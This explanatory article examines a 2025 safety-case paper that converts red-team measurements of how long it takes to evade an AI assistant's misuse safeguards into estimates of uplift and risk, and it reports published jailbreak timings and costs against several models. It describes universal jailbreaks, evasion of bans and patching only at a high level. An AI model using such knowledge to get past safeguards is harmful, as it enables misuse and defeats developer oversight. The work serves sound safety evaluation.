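# How "An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse" (Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk, Mai, Zhang and Davies, 2025) estimates uplift and risk

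## What does the paper estimate, and how does red teaming measure the effort of getting past safeguards?

Misuse safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop people from getting harmful help from its AI assistant. The developer may train the assistant to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate models that screen questions and answers), and ban users who keep making such requests. Developers test these safeguards through red teaming, in which they pay or otherwise reward people for showing that they can get past the safeguards.

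By early 2025, researchers had run red-teaming exercises on a large scale. This testing had also become urgent, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that their models were nearly capable enough that a safe release would depend on safeguards. But the results were hard to use. If a tester gets past an assistant's safeguards in nine hours, the company still does not know whether nine hours of effort would deter the people it worries about, or how much harm would follow if it did not.

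*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates uplift, which is the expected yearly harm with an AI assistant on the market minus the expected yearly harm without it. Red teaming measures the effort of getting past the safeguards, in time, and a small mathematical model converts that effort into expected harm. The result is used in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a given setting.

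Joshua Clymer was at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety; Jonah Weinbaum was at MATS, a research training programme; and Selena Zhang was at MIT. The other three authors, Robert Kirk, Kimberly Mai and Xander Davies, belong to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the Institute's own account of the work, identifies two things that were missing, a metric for how well safeguards work and a threshold on that metric for each level of risk.

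The paper's hypothetical developer has already found in tests that its pre-mitigation assistant, the version without safeguards that answers every request, would give people real help in causing large-scale harm. The developer therefore can't argue that the assistant is too weak to be dangerous, and has to show that safeguards make the post-mitigation assistant, the same system with safeguards, safe. The argument focuses on novice actors, who are lone would-be misusers with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice actor makes a misuse attempt by spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular pathway, such as writing a computer virus. The developer also sets a risk threshold, the highest expected harm it will accept, in deaths a year, money or some other unit.

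This narrow scope excludes skilled groups and every other pathway, so the developer needs a separate claim that the assistant cannot push risk over the threshold in any other way. The authors rely on expert assessment for that claim. Within the scope, they want each step to be conservative, meaning that any error should overstate the risk.

### The requests, the testers and the grades

First, experts on the pathway write a set of harmful requests that represents what a misuser would need to ask. The share of requests about each stage of the project roughly matches how often a real misuser would ask about that stage. Studies of how much AI systems help human participants can inform these shares. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see the requests or the process that generated them, since it could otherwise tune the safeguards to the test.

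Some of these requests are dangerous to show even to a red team. The developer may then use milder proxies, but it has to justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trains the assistant to refuse the proxies as thoroughly as the real requests. When a type of harm can be carried out in very many ways, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to harmless work, reasoning that people who cannot get help with these probably cannot get help with the rest.

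That "probably" matters because the request set could miss gaps in the safeguards, which would make them look better than they are. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests that found uneven coverage even within a single category of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak.

The red team consists of contractors and entrants in a public bug bounty. The developer hires contractors for their record in breaking safeguards and pays them a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate. Bounty entrants earn money only for requests they fulfil. To guard against contractors who do not really try, the developer bars them from holding shares in the company, since shareholders gain from a release and so from a failed attack, and drops those who do much worse than their peers. Dropping weaker contractors also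 makes the test more conservative, because the stronger attackers remain.

Testers get at least what a novice would have: the internet, other AI models, social media, black markets, a cash budget, and as much information about the safeguards as any user will be able to find. They may give the assistant any input, over any number of conversations, and submit whichever parts of its answers contain the information. A grader scores each submission from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the pre-mitigation assistant, which has no safeguards, would give. A high score means that the safeguards withheld little. The capability tests assess how dangerous the information is.

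Testers can also look for the easiest requests and do those first, whereas a real misuser needs answers in the order the project requires. This makes testers faster than a novice would be, so the estimate of a novice's effort is conservative. A developer that finds this too conservative could assign requests in random order, though according to the paper a random order may be too permissive. It could also model the order a misuser would follow and start different testers at different points in it, or let testers choose the order but score each tester by the category in which they have fulfilled the fewest requests.

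How to treat a wrong submission turns out to matter more than one might expect, and an appendix gives three rules for it:

- The most realistic rule hides the correct answer from the tester and imposes a heavy penalty for every wrong submission, because a novice who acts on bad instructions loses time as well. It is also the least conservative, since it makes the tester's job hardest.
- The rule in the authors' main example hides the answer but drops the penalty, and allows one submission every five minutes so that nobody can win by rapid guessing. Anthropic had run a bug bounty on these terms.
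- The most conservative rule gives testers the correct answer in advance. They can see at once where the assistant's reply goes wrong and press on that point, so they finish sooner and the safeguards earn less credit. The developer has to disqualify anyone who simply feeds the answer in and gets the assistant to repeat it.

Hiding the answers works only as long as testers do not know them, and the authors concede that this may not last. The answers to proxy questions may be on the open internet, and testers who work for months will meet the same requests again. The authors also advise testing for as long as the assistant is in use, which is hard to reconcile with their main example. A developer that follows this advice will probably drift towards the rule that gives testers the answers.

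Each tester's work produces a safeguard evasion cost curve, which shows the number of harmful requests fulfilled as a function of the time spent getting past safeguards. The whole curve shows differences that the time to first success misses. In an invented example, two testers each work for ten hours before the assistant first fulfils a harmful request. One has found a universal jailbreak, an easily applied method that makes the safeguarded assistant answer any harmful question as if it had no safeguards, and she gets forty more requests fulfilled in the eleventh hour. The other has found a method that works for only one question, and he needs ten more hours for the next. A misuser whose project takes dozens of answers could get them quickly with the first method but would still have most of the work left with the second.

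### Bans and patches

Two of the safeguards in the example would spoil this measurement if the developer left them running as normal.

Testers don't lose their accounts in the main evaluation. If the system kept banning them, they would spend their paid hours opening new accounts rather than looking for weaknesses, and the results would depend partly on who happened to be banned and when. Instead, the system tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, so they still have a reason to be careful.

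A separate ban evaluation measures how much time to add for each ban. A different red team tries to get round the identity checks that stop a banned user from opening a new account. If that takes fifteen hours on average (again an invented figure), a tester whom the system would have banned twice has thirty hours added. Some ways round identity checks are illegal, so the red team cannot try them, and experts have to estimate how much time they would save a criminal. The developer needs to run this test only once for a given set of checks, and may find the answer in existing studies. Converting a ban into hours leaves out deterrence. In the example, the developer also reports the worst cases to the police, and some novices would presumably stop at that point. Leaving this out overstates the risk, which is acceptable, but the estimate for illegal methods could overstate or understate it.

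Vulnerability patching is the other safeguard that is awkward to test. In the example, the developer collects jailbreaks that its classifiers catch, that people post online or that bounty hunters report, and retrains the assistant and the classifiers on them every 24 hours. A real misuser who finds a universal jailbreak can use only a few answers a day, because they spend the rest of the day on other parts of the project, and the jailbreak may be patched by the next day. A tester with no other work could get through the entire request set before the next patch. The main evaluation therefore applies patches every 24 hours or after a tester has fulfilled N requests, whichever comes first. N is the largest number of answers a misuser could benefit from in a day, which the example sets at three.

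Clymer and colleagues call this change conservative, but that is true only if N really is an upper limit. Patching more often makes the tester's task harder, which by itself lowers the measured risk. If some novice could benefit from ten answers a day, a test that patches after three would overstate the protection the safeguards give. The safety case supports its choice of N with expert assessment.

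Testers may also find very few jailbreaks against a well-defended assistant, in which case patching is rarely used and nobody learns how well it works. The paper proposes a separate evaluation for this situation. When one tester finds a jailbreak, the developer makes many edited variants of it, gives each to a different tester, and treats each as a hypothetical case. The developer can then observe the effect of patching many times from a single jailbreak.

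### From many curves to one

After these adjustments, the developer has one curve per tester and merges them into a single extrapolated function. For any amount of time spent on evasion, this function gives a distribution over the number of requests fulfilled. The distribution preserves the differences between testers, and the equations that follow require it because they treat the time needed for a given number of requests as a random variable.

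The paper describes the fit only as a smooth trendline and gives no formula for it. It says continuous testing is better, and that a developer that tests at intervals should extrapolate more conservatively because it has to project across the gaps. The fit will be least reliable where the safeguards are strongest. If most testers fulfil two or three requests and then stall, the part of the curve that matters for a long project is almost entirely extrapolated.

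### What testers measure in practice

Published results are much simpler than this. The best-known come from the AI Security Institute, where three of the paper's authors work. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart and timed how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. It took 10 minutes on the earlier model, using a weakness that was already public, and over 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long, using a new attack. The British government announced the result on 18 December 2025 in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and added that these were controlled tests and did not assess real-world risk.

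In the paper's method, seven hours is one point on one curve. By then, an expert had an attack that worked on most requests, and the curve would rise almost vertically from there unless bans or patches slowed the attacker. The figure doesn't show how much time those measures would add or how much the time varies between attackers. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but has published no number for the difference. It also notes, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because the test does not check whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could understand it. Grading each answer against the pre-mitigation assistant's, as the paper proposes, would address part of that objection.

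Davies, the co-author who leads the Institute's red team, called time-to-attack a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) and said that his team was working on better ones. He reported that getting one model to answer biological misuse requests took about 5 hours, while getting it to answer requests in other harmful categories took about 10 minutes. Across the latest models of different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. A curve measured for one pathway on one product therefore cannot be used for another, which is a good reason for the paper's requirement of a single pathway.

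Newer red-teaming results are also given in hours. In May 2026 the Institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). For the next model family, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to the July release, often within hours. These testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time, which no outside attacker can do. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific attacks, and the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

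OpenAI also measured the share of cybersecurity tasks that an attacker could complete with one fixed jailbreak. The best attack from its automated search succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after further work on the safeguards. This measure is useful for checking a patch, but it doesn't show how long an attack takes. OpenAI's threat model is closer to the reasoning behind the curve. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so the effort rises steeply for an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one. The company therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks. This argument concerns the slope of the curve, which the time to a first success doesn't measure.

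Other research measures this effort in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker using its automated toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every domain cost $58. The toolkit found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

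GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards looked strong in one test and failed within hours in another that same summer. Much of the difference comes from who the attackers were. FAR.AI's headline figures are based on a low-effort attacker who recombines known techniques, while the Institute's experts invent new ones and had inside knowledge of the defences. The paper's rules for choosing a red team favour the experts, because testers must be more capable than the novices they stand in for. A developer that followed those rules would enter hours in its model even if most novices would need weeks. Even a cost of $14,000 would not put an attack out of reach, because the paper's novice has up to $30,000 to spend.

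## How does that effort become an estimate of uplift and risk?

If a red-team exercise shows that getting answers out of the assistant takes longer than the answers would save, a misuser is better off without it. Clymer and colleagues would let experts make that judgement directly, without the uplift model. The model is for less clear-cut results, when evasion is slow but some people would still find it worth the time.

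The developer first estimates the harm that novices would cause in a year if the assistant did not exist. It then estimates the harm with the assistant on the market, first without safeguards and then allowing for the extra time that the safeguards make novices spend. The uplift is the harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the harm without the assistant.

Other researchers have estimated the risk without the assistant and with an unprotected one. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) considered lone attackers who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He put the present risk at about 2,000 expected deaths a year. His estimate rose to 14,000 (90% range 1,200 to 305,000) if AI let an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped to plan the attack.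 Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 2,000 and 8,000.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* draws on a larger panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that expected yearly damage from worms (malicious software that spreads by itself and damages data) would rise two- to fivefold if AI widely enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits.

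In all three cases, the unprotected AI multiplies the risk by between two and seven. Clymer and colleagues add a way to estimate the risk from a safeguarded assistant on the same scale, using the hours testers needed to get past its safeguards.

### The inputs and the equations

The model has seven inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of misuse attempts a year | Threat experts |
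| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Threat experts |
| f_T(t) | Willingness-to-pay distribution: how the time that novices will invest is spread among them | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt succeeds, given an investment of time t and no assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the pre-mitigation assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
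| Q | Requests that a novice makes per unit of time with the pre-mitigation assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests | Red teaming |

The curves p_none and p_pre are time-cost curves, showing how the chance of success grows with the time spent. E(r) is the inverse of the safeguard evasion cost curve, so it gives the time needed for r requests. It is the only one of the seven inputs that comes from red teaming.

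The same formula gives the risk in every scenario:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral is a weighted average. For each length of time t, it multiplies the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds by the share of novices who would invest that long, and then it adds up the results. This gives the success rate of an average attempt. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes in a year, and multiplying by D turns successes into harm. The developer uses p_none for the world without the assistant, p_pre for the unprotected assistant and a third curve, p_post, for the safeguarded one. The uplift is then

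U = R(post) − R(none)

Nobody measures p_post directly. The developer derives it from the other inputs:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

With safeguards, the novice makes the same progress, but later. Someone who makes Q requests a day reaches request number r after r/Q days with the unprotected assistant. With the safeguards in place, they reach it after r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the number of days spent on evasion, and they have the same chance of success. In this model, the delay reduces risk only because some people give up before they get that far. Suppose that a novice makes three requests a day and that evading the safeguards for 90 requests takes 20 days. The novice then has to wait until day 50 for the chance of success they would have had on day 30, and a novice who gives up on day 40 never gets there.

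E(r) varies between attackers, so the equation gives a different p_post for each one. To get a single curve, the developer has to average over the attackers. The paper leaves this step implicit, although it can noticeably change the estimate.

One of the model's six assumptions is that a, D and f_T(t) stay the same in every scenario. In the model, the assistant can change how likely an attempt is to succeed in a given time, but not how many people try, how long they persist or how much damage they do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) don't make this assumption in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, and then ask experts how AI would change these factors.

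The companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models three kinds of uplift. Attacks may succeed more often, attackers may launch more of them, and they may reach larger and better-defended victims. The model of Clymer and colleagues includes only the first. Righetti also accounts for AI's effect on how many people try. Among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology, he doubles the share of capable individuals who would attempt an attack in a given year.

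The narrower model is more practical because it uses time, which a red team can measure. To include the number of attempts, a developer would also need to know how many people a safeguarded assistant would tempt or deter, which jailbreaking tests can't measure.

The equations can also account for protections outside the assistant, such as Clymer and colleagues' example of hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. These measures don't change E(r), but they reduce either the damage per success, D, or the chance of success, with or without AI. For instance, halving D halves the uplift whatever the safeguards are.

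### A misprint and an unexplained abbreviation

The May 2025 text contains an error in the formula for the risk without an assistant. It has p_pre, the curve for the unprotected assistant, where p_none belongs. The intention is clear enough, since the authors define p_none just above and then never use it, and their summary describes the first step as the risk in a world without the assistant. The correct formula is

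R(none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

Copying the printed version into a spreadsheet would give a badly misleading result. R(none) would equal the risk from the unprotected assistant, so the uplift would be R(post) − R(pre). Evasion time can't be negative, and investing more time doesn't lower a novice's chance of success, so p_post can't be higher than p_pre. The printed uplift is therefore zero for an assistant with no safeguards and zero or negative for any other assistant, however dangerous it is. Clymer and colleagues appear to have published only this version, and there is no correction on the AI Security Institute's page for the paper.

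The same box of equations defines its terms for "PPP synthesis" attempts but doesn't expand the abbreviation. PPP very probably stands for "potential pandemic pathogen", which is how the US Department of Health and Human Services uses it. The paper is presented as neutral between threats, but a later part of its safety case also refers to novices developing pathogens. The model may have been built for biological weapons and generalised afterwards.

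The algebra doesn't depend on biology, but the model suits a slow project with many steps. The authors acknowledge that their argument is difficult to make when a small number of requests can cause significant harm.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. If every attempt succeeded, the harm, aD, would be 1,000 units a year. Of the novices, 60% spend 30 days on their attempt, 30% spend 90 days and 10% spend 360 days. Without an assistant, an attempt lasting t days has a t/3600 chance of success, so 360 days gives a 10% chance. The unprotected assistant raises the chance to t/900, a fourfold increase that is within the range of the published estimates. Novices make three requests a day.

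The table shows how much harm each group contributes in a year, for an unprotected assistant and for two kinds of safeguard:

| Time invested (share of novices) | No assistant | No safeguards | Evasion costs a third of a day per request | Evasion costs 45 days once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (60%) | 5 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 90 days (30%) | 7.5 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 360 days (10%) | 10 | 40 | 20 | 35 |
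| Total risk | 22.5 | 90 | 45 | 50 |
| Uplift | – | 67.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 |

Take the safeguards that cost a third of a day per request. At three requests a day, every day of work on the project now requires a day of evasion. Everything takes twice as long, the chance of success becomes t/1800, and the risk halves from 90 to 45. The uplift falls further, from 67.5 to 22.5, because 22.5 of the remaining 45 units would have occurred without the assistant. (The misprinted formula would give 45 − 90, or −45.)

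The gap between 45 and 22.5 matters when the developer compares its estimate with the risk threshold. If the threshold were 30, the assistant would pass on uplift (22.5) but fail on total risk (45). The paper uses both figures. Clymer and colleagues define the model's output as uplift, but their simulation for checking the developer's response time compares total risk with the threshold. Total risk is the more cautious choice, but if the existing risk is already above the threshold, even an assistant that provides no uplift would fail.

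The equations have a gap when safeguards are strong. If evading them takes more than one day per request, the calculated uplift becomes negative, and the developer would be claiming that its assistant makes the world safer. Reaching a 10% chance of success takes 360 days alone and 90 days with the unprotected assistant. At one day per request, evading the safeguards for the 270 requests made in those 90 days would add 270 days, bringing the total back to 360. The chance of success after t days would then be t/3600, the same as without the assistant.

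The figure is negative because novices in the equation keep using the assistant even when they would progress faster without it. Some people might do this, but it isn't conservative to assume they will. A simple fix is to make p_none the minimum value of p_post, which the printed equations don't do.

### Paying once or paying for every request

In the last column of the table, by contrast, finding a universal jailbreak takes 45 days, and every later request takes no further effort.

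The novices who invest 30 days give up before they find the jailbreak. Those who invest 90 days have 45 left for the project, the same as if they had to spend time on each request. The most patient novices lose 45 of their 360 days and contribute 35 units, not far below the 40 they would contribute with no safeguards. The total risk is 50 and the uplift 27.5. With the floor in place, the 30-day group would go ahead without the assistant and contribute 5 units, so the risk would be 55 and the uplift 32.5.

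Fulfilling 135 requests takes 45 days under either kind of safeguard, whether each request takes a third of a day or a single universal jailbreak takes all 45. A developer that recorded only the time its testers took to fulfil 135 requests would conclude that both sets of safeguards were equally strong. But the universal jailbreak takes longer than the repeated work for fewer than 135 requests and less time for more, so the shape of the evasion curve matters as well as its height.

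Whether repeated or one-off jailbreaking effort leaves less risk depends on how patient the misusers are. If the members of the 360-day group invested only 90 days, the risk would be 30 with repeated effort and 20 with one-off effort, or 25 with the floor. The ranking reverses because nobody continues long enough to benefit from requests that need no further jailbreaking. In the original example, the most patient 10% of novices account for 70% of the risk from the one-off jailbreak. An expert who misjudged the size of that group would distort the estimate more than a moderate error in the red team's timings would.

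Risk also depends on how much evasion time varies between attackers. Suppose that half the novices in each group would need 5 days to find the jailbreak and the other half 85 days. The average is still 45 days, but the risk is about 58 instead of 50. Compared with a 45-day search for everyone, the quick novices who invest 90 or 360 days gain 40 days of useful work and the slow ones lose 40, so the effects cancel out. Among those who invest 30 days, the quick ones gain 25 days and the slow ones lose nothing, because they would have run out of time even with a 45-day search. A developer that put only the average time into the model would understate the risk in this case, so it needs the full distribution of evasion times.

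Bans and daily patches are valuable partly because they force novices to keep working on jailbreaks after finding the first one. If a novice needed 45 days to find the first jailbreak and then, because of patches, one day of repairs for every three requests, the risk would fall from 50 to 25, or from 55 to 30 with the floor. Most of that reduction comes from the patient group, whose contribution drops from 35 to 17.5. These novices would spend more than three times as long keeping the jailbreak working as they spent finding it.

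## Which assumptions carry the estimate, and how does it handle uncertainty?

The uplift model rests on six simplifying assumptions. Clymer and colleagues write that some are false, but that all "can be made conservative". This is mostly right if the developer changes the equations, but cautious inputs alone are not always enough. For one input, the paper's recommended choice can lower the estimate.

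### Who tries, and when

The model assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, the minimum time that counts as an attempt. If someone did, the model would understate the risk, but the developer can fix this by lowering the cut-off. In the worked example, if another novice gave up after ten days for every one who made an attempt, those who gave up would add 11 units to the risk of 90 from the unprotected assistant, and between 5 and 6 to the risk of 45 when evasion takes a third of a day per request. The additions are small because people make little progress on a slow project in ten days, but far more people may be willing to spend ten days than a month.

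The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, spread evenly over time. The even spread affects only how quickly risk builds up after safeguards fail, not the yearly total. The fixed number matters more, because people who would not otherwise have tried may do so if an assistant makes a project look feasible. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker separately, since AI could both strengthen the incentive to attack and speed up each attack.

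A conservative estimate of uplift needs a lower number of attempts, a, for the world without the assistant than for the world with it. Using the highest plausible value for both works for total risk, but it can understate uplift by overstating the harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose the assistant, with safeguards that add a third of a day to each request, doubles the number of attempts. The risk with the assistant is then 90 instead of 45, and the risk without it is still 22.5, so the true uplift is 67.5. Doubling a in both worlds also doubles the risk without the assistant, to 45, so the calculated uplift is only 45.

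The model also assumes that attempts are independent. Average harm doesn't depend on this directly, because expected values add up whether or not the attempts are connected. But novices can share a jailbreak, so that others don't have to repeat one person's 45 days of searching. In that case the model understates the risk unless testers can use shared jailbreaks too, which is a good reason to give them access to social media and black markets. Connections between attempts can also reduce harm, for instance if one attack alerts the police to the next.

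Shared jailbreaks also concentrate harm in bad years. If the risk is 45 in the nine years out of ten when safeguards hold, and 90 in the year when a public jailbreak defeats them, the average is 49.5. A developer with a risk threshold of 50 would pass, even though the risk is far above the threshold in one year out of ten.

### What the assistant can change

The fourth assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. It might also make attacks more damaging, save the attacker money, or keep people going who would otherwise have quit. If half of the 30-day novices were encouraged to continue for 90 days, the risk with safeguards that add a third of a day to each request would rise from 45 to 55. A user's conversations may also give them away, which would lower the risk, but most of the plausible failures of this assumption would make the estimate too low.

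In the nine cyberattack scenarios of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase in risk. This suggests that the simpler model could miss a good deal, but it doesn't prove that model wrong, because the figures are estimates by experts and by language models standing in for experts.

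The developer can correct for this by giving a, D and f_T(t) separate values with and without the assistant, but the estimate then depends more heavily on inputs that red teaming cannot measure. In the cyberattack study, experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities.

The fifth assumption is that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant, and only spend more time on evasion. This is why 30-day novices had no chance of success in the model when evasion took a one-off 45 days, until the floor allowed for unaided work. Adding the floor raised the risk from 50 to 55.

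Even the corrected version assumes that novices use the assistant for everything or for nothing. A sensible novice would use it where evading the safeguards takes little effort and do the rest some other way. People can also seek help through requests that look harmless, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. Clymer and colleagues consider such requests "somewhat covered", because testers may word their requests however they like.

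A novice who uses the assistant selectively can pose much more risk than one who makes every request. In the worked example, 270 answers reduce the time needed for a 10% chance of success from 360 days to 90, so each answer saves a day on average. Suppose that half of the requests need no evasion, the other half take two days each, and the two kinds are mixed evenly through the project. If the novice makes every request, evasion takes 270 days and cancels the entire saving, so the risk is 22.5, the same as without the assistant. If the novice makes only the easy requests and does the rest of the work unaided, a 10% chance of success takes 225 days and the risk is 36.

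The main evaluation would probably avoid this mistake because testers may choose their own order. They would do the 135 easy requests first, the curve would show that short attempts get help with almost no effort, and the model would put the risk at about 47. That is too high overall, though still too low for the most patient group. The paper also offers a more realistic alternative, which it describes as still conservative, in which testers follow the order of the project. In this example, that alternative would give 22.5. Letting testers choose their own order therefore compensates for an error elsewhere in the model here, rather than only adding caution.

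### How many requests a day?

The last assumption is that a novice aims for a fixed number of requests a day and gains little from making more. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting this number at an upper bound for the whole pathway. In an appendix, they suggest that the developer could instead let the number vary during an attempt. This would take more threat modelling but give a less conservative result if the novice needs fewer answers at some stages.

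An upper bound is cautious in the patching test, where a higher N lets testers use a jailbreak for longer before the developer patches it. In the uplift equations it can have the opposite effect. The curve p_pre already fixes how much progress a novice makes in a day with the unprotected assistant. Q determines only how many answers that progress requires, and therefore how much evasion it requires. With evasion at a third of a day per request, the worked example gives:

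| Requests a day (Q) | Days of evasion per day of work | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 45 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 |

A developer that raised Q from three to six as a precaution would reduce its risk estimate by a third. The paper's advice makes sense if progress depends on the number of answers, because a novice who can use six a day then works twice as fast as one who can use three. But in that case the experts must also raise p_pre, and the equations don't require them to. If p_pre is unchanged, the cautious choice is a high N for the patching test and a low Q for the equations.

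The assumption can also fail if extra answers are useful, for example to a novice who finds a universal jailbreak and collects weeks' worth of answers before the next patch.

### One cautious number

The model outputs a single figure with no error bars. It accounts for uncertainty through its inputs, which experts are supposed to choose so that any error overstates the risk. The safety case itself gives only the words "expert assessment" as evidence that the assumptions and inputs are conservative.

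A very cautious estimate is good enough if it still falls below the risk threshold. If it doesn't, it may be too high only because several cautious assumptions have been multiplied together. An expert panel that doubles the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success to be safe ends up with a risk estimate eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues recognise that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. They leave developing reliable but less conservative evaluations to future work.

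Clymer et al. also call their method a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and that developers should be wary of the result if a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. That is reasonable, but developers can't tell from a single figure how sensitive the safety case is. They would at least have to change the inputs one at a time and see how the estimate changes.

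Cautious inputs don't fix the problem of averaging over attackers, which the paper leaves implicit. Suppose that half of the testers need no extra time to evade the safeguards and the other half need two-thirds of a day per request. The risk is 90 if all novices resemble the first half and 30 if they all resemble the second, so the mean risk is 60. A developer that used the average time, a third of a day, would estimate the risk at 45. If the risk threshold were 50, it would release an assistant that should have failed.

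Using the average evasion time can also overstate the risk, such as when evasion takes time only once and extra time on the project brings diminishing returns. Even the figure of 60 depends on assuming that skill at evasion is unrelated to patience. If the quick half included everyone willing to invest 90 or 360 days, the risk would be about 79. A developer that treated its best testers as typical would get 90, the same estimate as with no safeguards. The same red-team results can thus support estimates anywhere from 45 to 90, depending on how the developer averages them.

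The estimate should average over differences between attackers, but uncertainty about the inputs is most naturally shown as a range around the result. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* produces such a range by simulation. Each expert gives a best guess for an input, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for every input from distributions fitted to these answers and calculates the risk each time. A developer could use the resulting distribution of risks to estimate the chance that the true risk exceeds its threshold.

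In almost every scenario, this distribution widened as the assumed AI became more capable. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so knowing any one of them better would not have reduced it much. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It also warns that experts find rare catastrophes hard to judge intuitively, and it would prefer to model them separately.

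Clymer and colleagues' model could be run in the same way without any new red teaming. Doing so would not remove the difficulty that Murray and colleagues see in attaching probabilities to safety cases. They argue that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim supporting it. If a case rests on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

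### How well do experts know the curves?

A laboratory trial gives some idea of how uncertain p_none and p_pre are. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial roughly compares having no assistant with having a pre-mitigation assistant. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

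Three of these tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable benefit.

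If these ratios replaced the fourfold increase in the worked example, the risk from the unprotected assistant would be about 32, with a range from 17 to 59, and the uplift before any safeguards would be between −6 and 36. This is only an illustration, because the ratios apply to a typical task and a real project combines many tasks. The trial also covers only one length of attempt, whereas the model requires estimates for every length, including the long attempts by patient novices who account for much of the risk.

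Because success rates were low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Other measures showed signs of a benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, since models, tools and users' skills are improving.

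The participants' use of AI is also relevant to the assumption of a fixed number of requests. They sent 23 prompts a day on average, but some hardly used the models at all, and heavier users were no more successful at the cell-growing task. A request in Clymer and colleagues' sense may take many prompts to fulfil, so a developer that counted prompts for Q and requests for E(r) would greatly overestimate the delay that its safeguards cause.

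Experts did not foresee the result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and generalists with strong forecasting records. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off, forecasting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

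These errors exaggerated the danger. However, overestimating how many novices succeed without AI also makes uplift look smaller, so it is conservative only if the developer compares total risk with its threshold. More importantly, the estimates were best guesses with no deliberate safety margin, so guesses on another question could be too low.

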